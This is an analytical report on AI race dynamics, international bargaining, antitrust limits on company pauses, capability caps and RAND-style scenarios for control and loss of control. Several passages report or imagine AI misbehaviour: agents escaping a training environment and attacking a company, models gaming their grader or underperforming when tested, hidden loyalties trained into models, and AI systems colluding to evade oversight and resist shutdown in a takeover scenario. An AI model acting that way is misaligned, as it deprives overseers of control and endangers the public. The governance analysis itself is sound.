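- A discovery is worth α per period to a country that alone has it, or α/2 to each country if both have it.
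- After seeing the results, the country that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Under the deal, the lagging country does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the lagging country one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either country breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. The deal saves the lagging country the cost of research and ensures that the leader reaches transformative AI first. Both countries also have fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the lagging country receives technology that the leader has already tested.

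Stafford and Trager work through a case in which ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1, κ is 4 and the expected cost of accidents, λφ, is 0.25. Future payoffs count 5% less with each period of delay. Whether the deal holds depends on how far ahead the leader is:

| Size of the lead | Leader prefers | Laggard prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The deal | Racing |
| 2 discoveries | The deal | The deal |
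| 3 or more | Racing | The deal |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries, because sharing one permanently reduces its value to the leader from 0.9 to 0.45 per period. If the leader refuses and the laggard starts doing research, accidents lower the leader's payoff by only 0.25 per period, and the leader will almost certainly win anyway.

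The lead has to be in this middle range only if everyday discoveries are valuable enough that a laggard with no hope of catching up would still do research. Otherwise, such a laggard drops out without being offered anything.

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. If the loser of the race is worse off by only 1 per period instead of 4, the difference between winning and losing falls from 5 to 2, and the leader will not share at any gap. Poor control could similarly discourage sharing. If the winner had only a 40% chance of controlling transformative AI, and uncontrolled AI would hurt both countries equally no matter who built it, the difference between winning and losing would again be 2. Both countries would have more reason to want a moratorium, but in this bargain the leader keeps going. The model therefore fits a world in which rivals worry about accidents during the race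 but expect the winner to control what it builds.

### Why knowledge can work better than money

The leader could pay the laggard to stop, but the gap would then widen with every discovery. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to pose a threat, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that saw this coming would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, so its threat to do so stays believable. Stafford and Trager find that this advantage matters most when everyday discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off. In some other cases, of the two, only payment works.

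The bargain can also work with some secrecy. A laggard that could do research unseen might still choose not to if transformative AI were far off or if accidents were likely enough to expose the research. A leader that can hide its discoveries could promise to share one at fixed intervals instead of after each success. This arrangement is fragile because the laggard can't distinguish a leader that has had bad luck and has nothing left to share from one that is cheating.

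Sharing does not solve the commitment problem at the end of the race. A leader that reaches transformative AI no longer needs the laggard's restraint. In the model, the laggard accepts this because it has no better option, but the model leaves out war and sabotage. A real government that expected to lose 4 per period forever might attack before the leader finished.

### When sharing backfires

In the worked example, if a leader two discoveries ahead shared an extra one, its lead would shrink to one and the laggard would then prefer to race. An international body that published all its safety research could have the same effect if that research also helped people build more capable systems, as much safety research does.

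Sharing information about who is ahead can also be dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race for a dangerous military technology in which states trade safety for speed. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, which lowers the risk, while those that learn they are close have more reason to sacrifice safety. An institution might therefore do better to share methods for preventing accidents than a detailed ranking of its members' systems.

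Nuclear technology offers some evidence on whether such a trade works. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear powers promised to help them with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries are able to make a bomb, but only nine have one. Military alliances and other pressures also contributed to this restraint.

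Civilian nuclear assistance may have made weapons easier to build. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received it were more likely to seek and acquire the bomb, although one of those studies also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers began to require that recipients join non-proliferation agreements. A similar requirement seems sensible for AI, since a shared model would be even easier to copy or adapt than a reactor. But it would be harder to enforce, because a supplier can stop sending uranium to a country that breaks its promise but cannot take back an algorithm.

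### Why an inspectorate may not fit

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call the idea of an IAEA for AI fundamentally flawed. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. To check a general-purpose AI model, they might need to see algorithms and training data that both the army and the economy rely on. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look so similar and overlap so much that an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too many secrets.

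The neutral data centres that Harack and colleagues propose might shrink the dead zone by keeping those secrets from inspectors, but they would help much less with AI in weapons.

Enforcement could be a bigger problem. When the IAEA finds a serious violation, its board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. This arrangement works tolerably well for weaker countries, and the NPT never required the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same inspections as everyone else. An AI inspectorate would mainly need to inspect the two strongest states, and either could veto any punishment by the Council. Its reports would still be useful as evidence, but the other state would have to act on them.

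### The AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, rather than control AI itself. They point to rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground. The superpowers did this for practical reasons, but it also made it easier to tell a weapon from a civilian rocket.

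AI could make weapons harder to distinguish from civilian technology. A crewed warship needs cabins and life-support equipment, but a military could fit missile launchers to an ordinary cargo ship that steers itself. Vaynman and Volpe suggest keeping such weapons recognisable by having military AI carry a cryptographic watermark, run on separate hardware and networks, or explain its decisions in a form that auditors can follow.

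Vaynman and Volpe call the group that would set these standards an "AI cartel". Its members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on outsiders, who would have to adopt the cartel's standards to get advanced military AI or security guarantees. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes the United States, Russia and France and barred India from sensitive technology until a disputed exemption in 2008. They doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have built competitive models despite American limits on chip exports. They think an agreement between Washington and Beijing would also be too narrow, because it would leave out other capable states and the companies that build most AI.

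Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI and could insist on certified products. Firms also want to avoid being shut out of markets. The American chemical industry, for example, faced possible losses of $600 million a year if it was excluded from trade under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The obvious way to cheat is to leave off the watermark that identifies a system as military. Because an unmarked system could still be military, the cartel would have to audit its members and look for unmarked weapons, which would bring back some of the intrusive inspection it was meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe hope that early adoption would make the standards hard to abandon later.

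They also say a cartel could work if nobody could keep a secret lead for long or gain much from one, and if reaching artificial general intelligence first could not give any state a massive advantage in a pre-emptive attack. A government that expects a decisive strategic advantage should therefore not rely much on the cartel. The cartel would also not help much with loss of control. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July belonged to a commercial company, so even a perfect separation of military and civilian AI would not have stopped them.

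### Ending a moratorium

If nobody can control superintelligence, a moratorium addresses the danger more directly than a cartel or a safety-knowledge body. Its members need to agree on when the ban ends, but not on who should own the technology, because nobody gets it.

If lifting a ban on superintelligence requires the consent of both leading states, either can keep the ban in place after the danger has passed, perhaps because that state would lose the race that followed. If either can leave freely, the ban may last only until one of them thinks it has learned to control superintelligence. That state would also have a reason to keep its discovery secret, since explaining it to other members would help its rival catch up.

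Sharing research on control during the ban would reduce this problem, because the two states would be more likely to learn how to control superintelligence at about the same time. But the common danger that led to the ban would then be gone, and the states would be left in a dispute over power. This is another reason for them to agree early on how they will share superintelligence.

### A joint laboratory as a prize

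A joint laboratory would partly settle that dispute from the start. Members would pool their best researchers and chips and share the results, so no one would need to race. One large project would also be easier to monitor than dozens of small ones, as long as members could be confident that nobody was running a secret competitor.

The laboratory would become more tempting to seize as it got better at controlling its AI. Suppose two members are each entitled to half of the benefits, and one considers trying to take everything, knowing it will get nothing if it fails. If control is perfectly reliable, the theft is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 50%. If the system would obey only half the time once stolen, but the laboratory could keep it safe, even a theft certain to succeed would be worth no more than the member's existing half.

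The host government could seize the laboratory without using force by passing a law to nationalise it, or a few researchers could train a hidden loyalty into the model. To guard against this, the members could put the laboratory in a third country, split the model's weights between two sites or require both rivals to approve every major training run. Each safeguard would slow the work, and joint approval, like joint custody of a model, would give each rival a veto. Delays and vetoes might be acceptable when the main fear is losing control, but much less so once people depend on the laboratory's services.

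### Shares and votes

Intelsat, a satellite consortium, shows how an institution can deal with very unequal members. The American company Comsat initially held a share of about 61%. Under a later agreement, each member's share depended on how much it used the satellites, and votes on the board were proportional to shares, but no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A separate assembly gave every state one vote. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped found its own network. Its absence did little harm to a telephone service, but a similar absence would be a serious failure for a body meant to prevent an AI race.

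The voting rule can matter as much as each member's share of the votes. Suppose the United States and China each hold 40% of the votes in an AI consortium, and ten other countries hold 2% each. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, the smaller members never affect the result, because the two leaders can pass anything together, while one leader and all ten smaller members have only 60%. If a simple majority is enough, the smaller members decide every question on which the leaders disagree. The United States and China would probably accept that rule for setting prices but not for approving a more powerful model.

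A satellite also does little except relay signals, whereas an AI system could plan an attack for any member that had bought time on it. The consortium would therefore have to check how members used their shares. If the consortium could not control the system well enough to make it refuse such requests, dividing the shares fairly would not make the members safe from each other.

### States outside the two leaders

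Some smaller states have considerable bargaining power because they can withhold things that larger states need. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which dominate key steps in making AI chips, could each make a moratorium or an inspection regime much easier to enforce. Other countries could offer a site for a neutral data centre, inspectors whom both the United States and China trust, or the electricity to run a joint laboratory. These advantages could shrink if the two powers learned to make everything themselves, so smaller states would be wise to bargain early.

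States without nuclear weapons got better terms in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because they demanded them. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but many countries objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without it. The superpowers particularly wanted the signatures of several states that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The final text promised all members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses, and Stafford and Trager argue that this was essential to winning them over. The historian Dane Swango disputes part of this account, arguing that the United States did not think it was committing itself to help every state that gave up the bomb.

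The two leaders already compete for support. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Such countries could ask for computing power, training or cheap access to models in return for backing one side's standards. They could also use their votes in the UN General Assembly, which is one reason they might prefer the UN to a cartel that sets rules for them from outside.

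Smaller countries' bargaining power depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled. If nobody can control it, any country with enough chips could endanger everyone, so even a fairly small holdout could demand large concessions for joining a moratorium. If control is reliable, the leading countries have less to fear from a country that is far behind, and may not care whether it signs. That country would be more at risk from the leaders, since an agreement between the United States and China not to threaten each other would not necessarily protect anyone else.

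Outsiders might therefore ask for fixed terms and regular reviews, so that they can renegotiate a bargain that has turned out badly. The NPT's members had that chance in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term was ending. They extended the treaty indefinitely, although the nuclear powers had not given up their weapons.

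## Competition among AI companies and their bargaining with governments

Any agreement on AI between the United States and China would also have to bind companies, because companies build most of the world's advanced AI. Companies compete under different conditions from states. They sell AI long before anyone reaches superintelligence, they answer to investors and courts, and the law limits which agreements they can make with rivals. Their governments can also regulate them or take them over.

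### What a pause costs a company

In most race models, the main prize goes to whoever finishes first. But a company also earns money along the way, which it needs to buy chips for its next AI model. Suppose holding back a new model would lose a company 3 units of income a month to its rivals. A six-month pause would then cost it 18 units, even if nobody got any closer to superintelligence during the pause.

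The company also bears only part of the danger it creates, as in Gan's simulation. Suppose carrying on for those six months raises the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the disaster would do 100,000 units of harm to the world, including 1,000 to the company's owners. The expected harm is 100 for the world but only 1 for the owners, so they gain by carrying on.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, so their directors can choose to pause development. But investors who dislike that decision can refuse to fund the next model, and a company that spends billions on chips will eventually need their money.

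Two American companies have one advantage over two states, because they share a government that could order both to wait and punish whichever cheated. That order would not bind Chinese companies, which is one reason arguments about regulating AI so often become arguments about China.

### What competition law permits

Altman wrote in *Our principles* (April 2026) that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. American law lets any company slow down on its own, but rivals face legal risk if they agree to slow down together.

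Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as deals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. A pact to hold back the best AI models might look like a deal to limit output.

Concern for safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected any defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Informal support from officials doesn't help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to prop up prices, and the Court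 held that this gave them no immunity.

Antitrust law still allows companies to cooperate in several ways. They can jointly lobby for regulation, even regulation that would hurt their competitors. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, so joint research on controlling AI is much safer legally than an agreement to halt development. Companies can also write technical standards together if the process is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. A smaller AI company could bring a similar complaint against a capability limit written by the leading companies.

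The Defense Production Act offers a more direct way to organise a pause. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if they follow its procedures. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020. A pause organised this way would carry less antitrust risk than one companies arranged among themselves.

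European law bans anticompetitive agreements too, but exempts some whose benefits consumers share. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies could face the same objection if they agreed to do no more than a common minimum of safety work.

### Control as a shared danger and as a product

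When companies have poor control of their AI systems, one company's failure can hurt its competitors. OpenAI's runaway agents attacked another AI company in July, and a more serious accident could lead governments to restrict the whole industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at any plant threatened all of them. AI companies have the same reason to care about each other's safety, although each would still prefer that its rivals be the ones to slow down.

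As AI companies get better at controlling their systems, they can sell that control. A bank will pay more for an AI agent that reliably follows instructions than for one that occasionally withdraws money from the wrong account, so competition can reward research on control. But customers mostly pay for the kind of control that protects them. They have little reason to pay extra to prevent a rare disaster that would mainly hurt strangers, and some would use an obedient system to harm other people.

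Reliable control of AI is also valuable to armies and intelligence agencies. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If a company solves the control problem, its government may therefore worry less about accidents and take much more interest in who gives the AI its orders.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would no longer be able to do useful safety research at the frontier.

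In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. Within a week, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures from safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

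Anthropic's argument makes sense in a coordination game, where pausing alone is a mistake if everyone else is racing. But a promise to pause is most useful when competition gives a company strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic gave up its promise because of competition. The argument also depends on how much Anthropic's safety research helps compared with how much its presence speeds up the race, which outsiders cannot easily measure. Either way, the episode shows the weakness of a pledge that a company can rewrite. In Patell and Guest's terms, Anthropic had tied its hands, but the penalty for dropping the pledge was too small to prevent it from doing so.

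### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI also says that a company loses ground to competitors when it alone shows restraint. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on superintelligence, partly to keep cautious companies from falling behind.

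Under their proposal, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same.

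OpenAI's leaders used to be more pessimistic about stopping development. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The two positions are compatible, because a company can refuse to build a system without being able to stop others from building it. But this means the new proposal depends heavily on other companies and on governments.

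Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, some critics had already called OpenAI's earlier policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company that wanted to avoid regulation might well prefer a vague limit that nobody enforced, but a company that sincerely wanted restraint might also make this proposal if it could not settle the details alone.

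OpenAI gave something up by publishing its own scores, since competitors can use them to see how its models are progressing. But it has already given that up, so publishing the scores doesn't prove that OpenAI would stop at a limit later. OpenAI also argues in the same essay that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A common limit could preserve some of that competition by holding back a company that is pulling far ahead, but it could also protect today's leading companies if no others could afford the safeguards.

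In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says each company could adopt the proposal's common limits individually. Separate commitments would look less like an illegal pact than a joint contract would. A court might still find an agreement if each company's promise depended on the others keeping theirs, but the promises would be much less useful without that condition.

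### Why perplexity can mislead

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". The measure comes from pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Researchers often report the same information as pretraining loss, and lower values are better for both measures.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists some of the examples from Kaplan's reply:

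| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.88, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

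oaoage reports two further objections. A company could shift its score by changing how it trains or tests a model, and a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Højmark and colleagues' study gives some support to that last worry, since the grader's influence on o3 grew during reinforcement learning. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies are improving but not which one is ahead. A limit of 0.88 at OpenAI might be far stricter or looser than the same number at Anthropic.

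Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised similar problems but still thought perplexity was a highly useful measure. OpenAI's figures show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a perplexity cap at GPT-4's level would hardly have slowed the company over that period. Pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.2. A METR employee quoted in the article preferred perplexity to a limit on computing power because perplexity also reflects how efficiently developers use their chips.

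A cap might slow AI progress by about half. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the frontier would otherwise gain 10 points a year, a cap might therefore still allow about 5, which would roughly double the time available for safety research at each capability level. But Ivanov doubts that the result would hold if companies put all their effort into methods the cap did not cover.

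Anthropic would rather combine several measures. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers, but they may be harder to measure, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might deliberately perform badly. Kaplan and OpenAI agree on the more basic point that companies should tie further progress to their ability to oversee it. Each company has an interest in a measure that constrains its competitors more than itself, so outsiders should probably not let either company choose the measure alone.

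### Outside assessors

Both companies gave outsiders access that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

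These arrangements provide some of what the proposal for limits lacks. An assessor inside a company can check whether the company ran the tests it described, without revealing the company's secrets to a competitor. METR works with both companies, so it might help them apply a common measure consistently.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish what it finds, and even small redactions can remove something important and leave outsiders guessing. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who guessed without inside information that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contained the company's perplexity figures. A Chinese official would also have little reason to trust an American company or an American nonprofit chosen by it.

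### What companies and governments want from each other

Governments can offer companies contracts, export licences and protection from antitrust law. Companies can offer capable models and knowledge of what those models can do. How the two sides divide the gains depends largely on what each could do without the other.

Procurement is the simplest case. In 2025, the US Defense Department made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. With four suppliers, the department could drop one. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed an agreement with OpenAI, and Anthropic sued. If no other company had had a model as good as Claude, the department would have had a stronger reason either to accept Anthropic's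 terms or to take the model by force.

Export controls help AI developers by stopping their Chinese rivals from buying the best chips, but chipmakers lose customers. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Selling exceptions in this way may make it harder for a government to convince other countries that its controls are purely about security.

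Government access to models matters because developers know much more about their systems than officials do. A company has reason to stress its model's power when it wants government support, and the model's safety when it wants to avoid regulation. Officials who can test a model early depend less on the company's word. Without such access, they could be in the position of the participants in RAND's exercise, who had to advise the president about a company's unverified claim to have built artificial general intelligence.

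The most visible bargain so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its voluntary commitments include internal and external audits and oversight by company boards, and the White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

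Whether the Accord becomes law matters more than its wording. If audits are voluntary, a careful company is at a disadvantage when its competitors skip theirs, but a legal duty would apply to all of them. Altman has already cited the Accord as a basis for discussing perplexity limits. But the *Socony-Vacuum* decision suggests that a presidential signing ceremony would not by itself protect companies from antitrust liability if they agreed to hold back their products.

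A government could also take over a company. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Such a programme could hire companies instead of seizing them. A seizure would probably need Congress's approval, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills without it in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). The government might also get the chips and models but lose the researchers who know how to control them. If AI systems could be controlled more reliably, they would be more useful to the government and a takeover would be more tempting, unless only the company's own staff could control them.

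### The race with China as an argument

Companies often invoke China when they bargain with Washington. Rendall and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024, Altman argued that the world had to choose between "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). Such arguments can support public spending, lighter domestic regulation and tighter export limits, all of which may help an American developer.

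*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, treats technology companies as power brokers in the supposed AI race. Rendall and colleagues cite it among works on how the idea of a race took hold in the United States. They doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, companies that say a race is under way may help to start one.

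China does have capable developers, and an American pause may well help them, even if companies have an interest in saying so. But China's capability can also be a reason to seek shared rules. In September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, called for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents, but also for the United States to lead. One way to test a company's argument about China is to ask whether it would accept a limit on its own models if Chinese companies accepted the same one.

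### Why foreign governments may not see a private company

Chinese military researchers' reaction to AlphaGo suggests that Chinese officials may not distinguish sharply between OpenAI and the American government. Patell and Guest point out that the ties between companies and the government may also become closer.

Recent events give mixed evidence about how independent American AI companies are from their government. A Chinese analyst who doubts their independence could point to the defence awards and to company leaders meeting at the White House. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests more independence, but it also shows how hard the government will push a company that refuses. Americans reason similarly about China, often citing its 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work, as evidence that no Chinese company can refuse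 its government.

These suspicions would make it even harder for Washington to convince Beijing that a company's accident was not a deliberate attack. They also limit what a company's promises can achieve abroad. OpenAI can promise to stop at a certain level of capability, but the American government could still ask another company to go further.

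## Scenarios in which control succeeds and scenarios in which it fails

Governments and companies have to bargain before anyone knows whether people will be able to control superintelligence. One way to plan for this is to describe several possible futures and ask what each would require. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND (2025), describes eight. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any intellectual task people can do. The researchers revised their scenarios after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and gave priority to futures with large effects over likely ones.

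The scenarios turn on two dimensions. The first is how centralised development is, and the second is who ends up with more power.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

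Controllability matters in every scenario, but it is not one of the dimensions. In the four scenarios where a state gains power, people control AI well enough to use it. In The AGI Coup, they lose control altogether. The Wild Frontier falls in between, because some of its many operators control their systems and others don't. The column where both countries lose power therefore includes both a world run by AI systems and one where smaller groups of people gain power at the expense of states.

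### One state dominates

In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. Rivals are more than a year behind in building it and several years behind in using it. AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government controls development directly and decides who gets access, instead of letting the technology spread. This scenario requires reliable control, effective limits on chip exports, and security good enough to stop rivals from stealing the models.

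In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China dominates because it uses AI more widely, exports surveillance technology and replaces low-skilled workers with robots, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AI could also solve a problem for dictators, whose subordinates often hide bad news from them, but this assumes the AI is honest. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that some models learn to give answers their grader favors, and such a model might also tell a dictator what he wants to hear.

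A dominant state has little need for its rival's consent, so the rival depends on promises it obtained earlier. The rival may also attack before the gap grows too wide. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears permanent decline and considers drastic action, such as threatening to take Taiwan by force. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which followed American economic sanctions. They add that China's nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which Japan lacked then, might restrain it.

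### Rival states each control their AI

In two scenarios, several states end up with AI they can control. In the first, which favours the United States, defences keep up with attacks, and the United States and its allies jointly deny chips to their adversaries. In the second, Cold War 2, the United States and China try to deny each other the technology but develop roughly equal systems anyway. By then they trust each other too little to coordinate on safety.

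The value of export controls depends heavily on how much a small lead is worth. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether a country that quickly copies the leader would get most of the benefits. If it would, export controls might achieve less than their supporters hope while still adding to mistrust.

Ordinary arms control is most useful in this scenario. Both governments can control their AI systems, so both can keep promises about them, and neither is strong enough to ignore the other. But because neither expects its own AI to escape, their main reason to negotiate is fear of each other. Pavel and colleagues suggest greater transparency and informal talks between experts outside government.

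### Authority is shared

None of RAND's eight scenarios has rivals jointly controlling a working AGI. The interviewers showed experts a scenario called The New Renaissance, in which development continues under strict controls and science flourishes, but it is not among the final eight.

In The Corked Bottle, a scenario by Pavel and colleagues, an AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure, and frightened governments sign a treaty that limits AI development and lets monitors into data centres. But the United States and China both keep funding forbidden work in secret, because verification is patchy and each suspects the other. Pavel and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma.

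The scenario also depends on some luck. The accident has to happen early enough for governments to act, and AGI has to stay expensive enough that only a few of them need to sign.

A joint laboratory would go further by giving its members AI they could use, but a single project also gives whoever takes control of it a great deal of power.

### A small group seizes power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power within a country, including an established democracy. The people most likely to do this are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies.

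Today even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay an order or leak it, and workers can strike. A ruler therefore has to keep many people at least fairly content. If AI systems do all these jobs, the ruler can ignore what those people want. The ruler's allies are no safer, since AI could replace them too after a coup.

Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 20 officials, each of whom has a 90% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is about 12%. Now suppose copies of one AI system hold all 20 jobs. The copies will probably all respond the same way, so if the system has a 90% chance of complying, the order succeeds about 90% of the time.

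Forethought describes three ways this could come about:

- Institutions could openly build AI that is too loyal to their leaders. An army in a hurry might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
- Someone could give AI a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might have its systems pass a hidden allegiance on to their successors, which the government later buys.
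- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outplan everyone else.

All three require AI far more capable than today's, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it. They do not require control to work. A group might stage a coup with AI that only seems obedient, and the AI might later take power from the group.

Proposed safeguards include audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties, AI that refuses to help anyone break the law, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments could also buy AI from several suppliers. If each supplier's system had a 20% chance of obeying an illegal order, and their failures were independent, an order that needed four systems to obey would succeed only 0.16% of the time. But systems trained in similar ways might well fail together.

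Foreign governments have a stake in these safeguards. Many of the restraints that Patell and Guest recommend, such as giving Congress more say over the use of force, work only if the president still needs other people's cooperation. A coup in the leading country could suddenly remove those restraints, along with any reassurance they gave a rival.

### A sudden takeover by AI

In the best-known scenario for losing control of AI, a single system rapidly improves itself until it can overpower everyone. It would need an enormous lead to do this, because a system only slightly better than others would have to defeat people who had powerful AI of their own.

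The AGI Coup involves many AI systems instead of one. Companies use AI to speed up AI research, which soon produces clearly superhuman systems, and armies come to depend on them. Anyone more cautious falls behind. The systems then work together towards their own goals, and they become so essential that people cannot turn them off even after noticing them misbehave.

Pavel and colleagues list four assumptions behind this story:

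- Capable AI systems can develop goals that conflict with people's interests.
- Human oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them.
- The systems collude effectively.
- Together they can overthrow governments.

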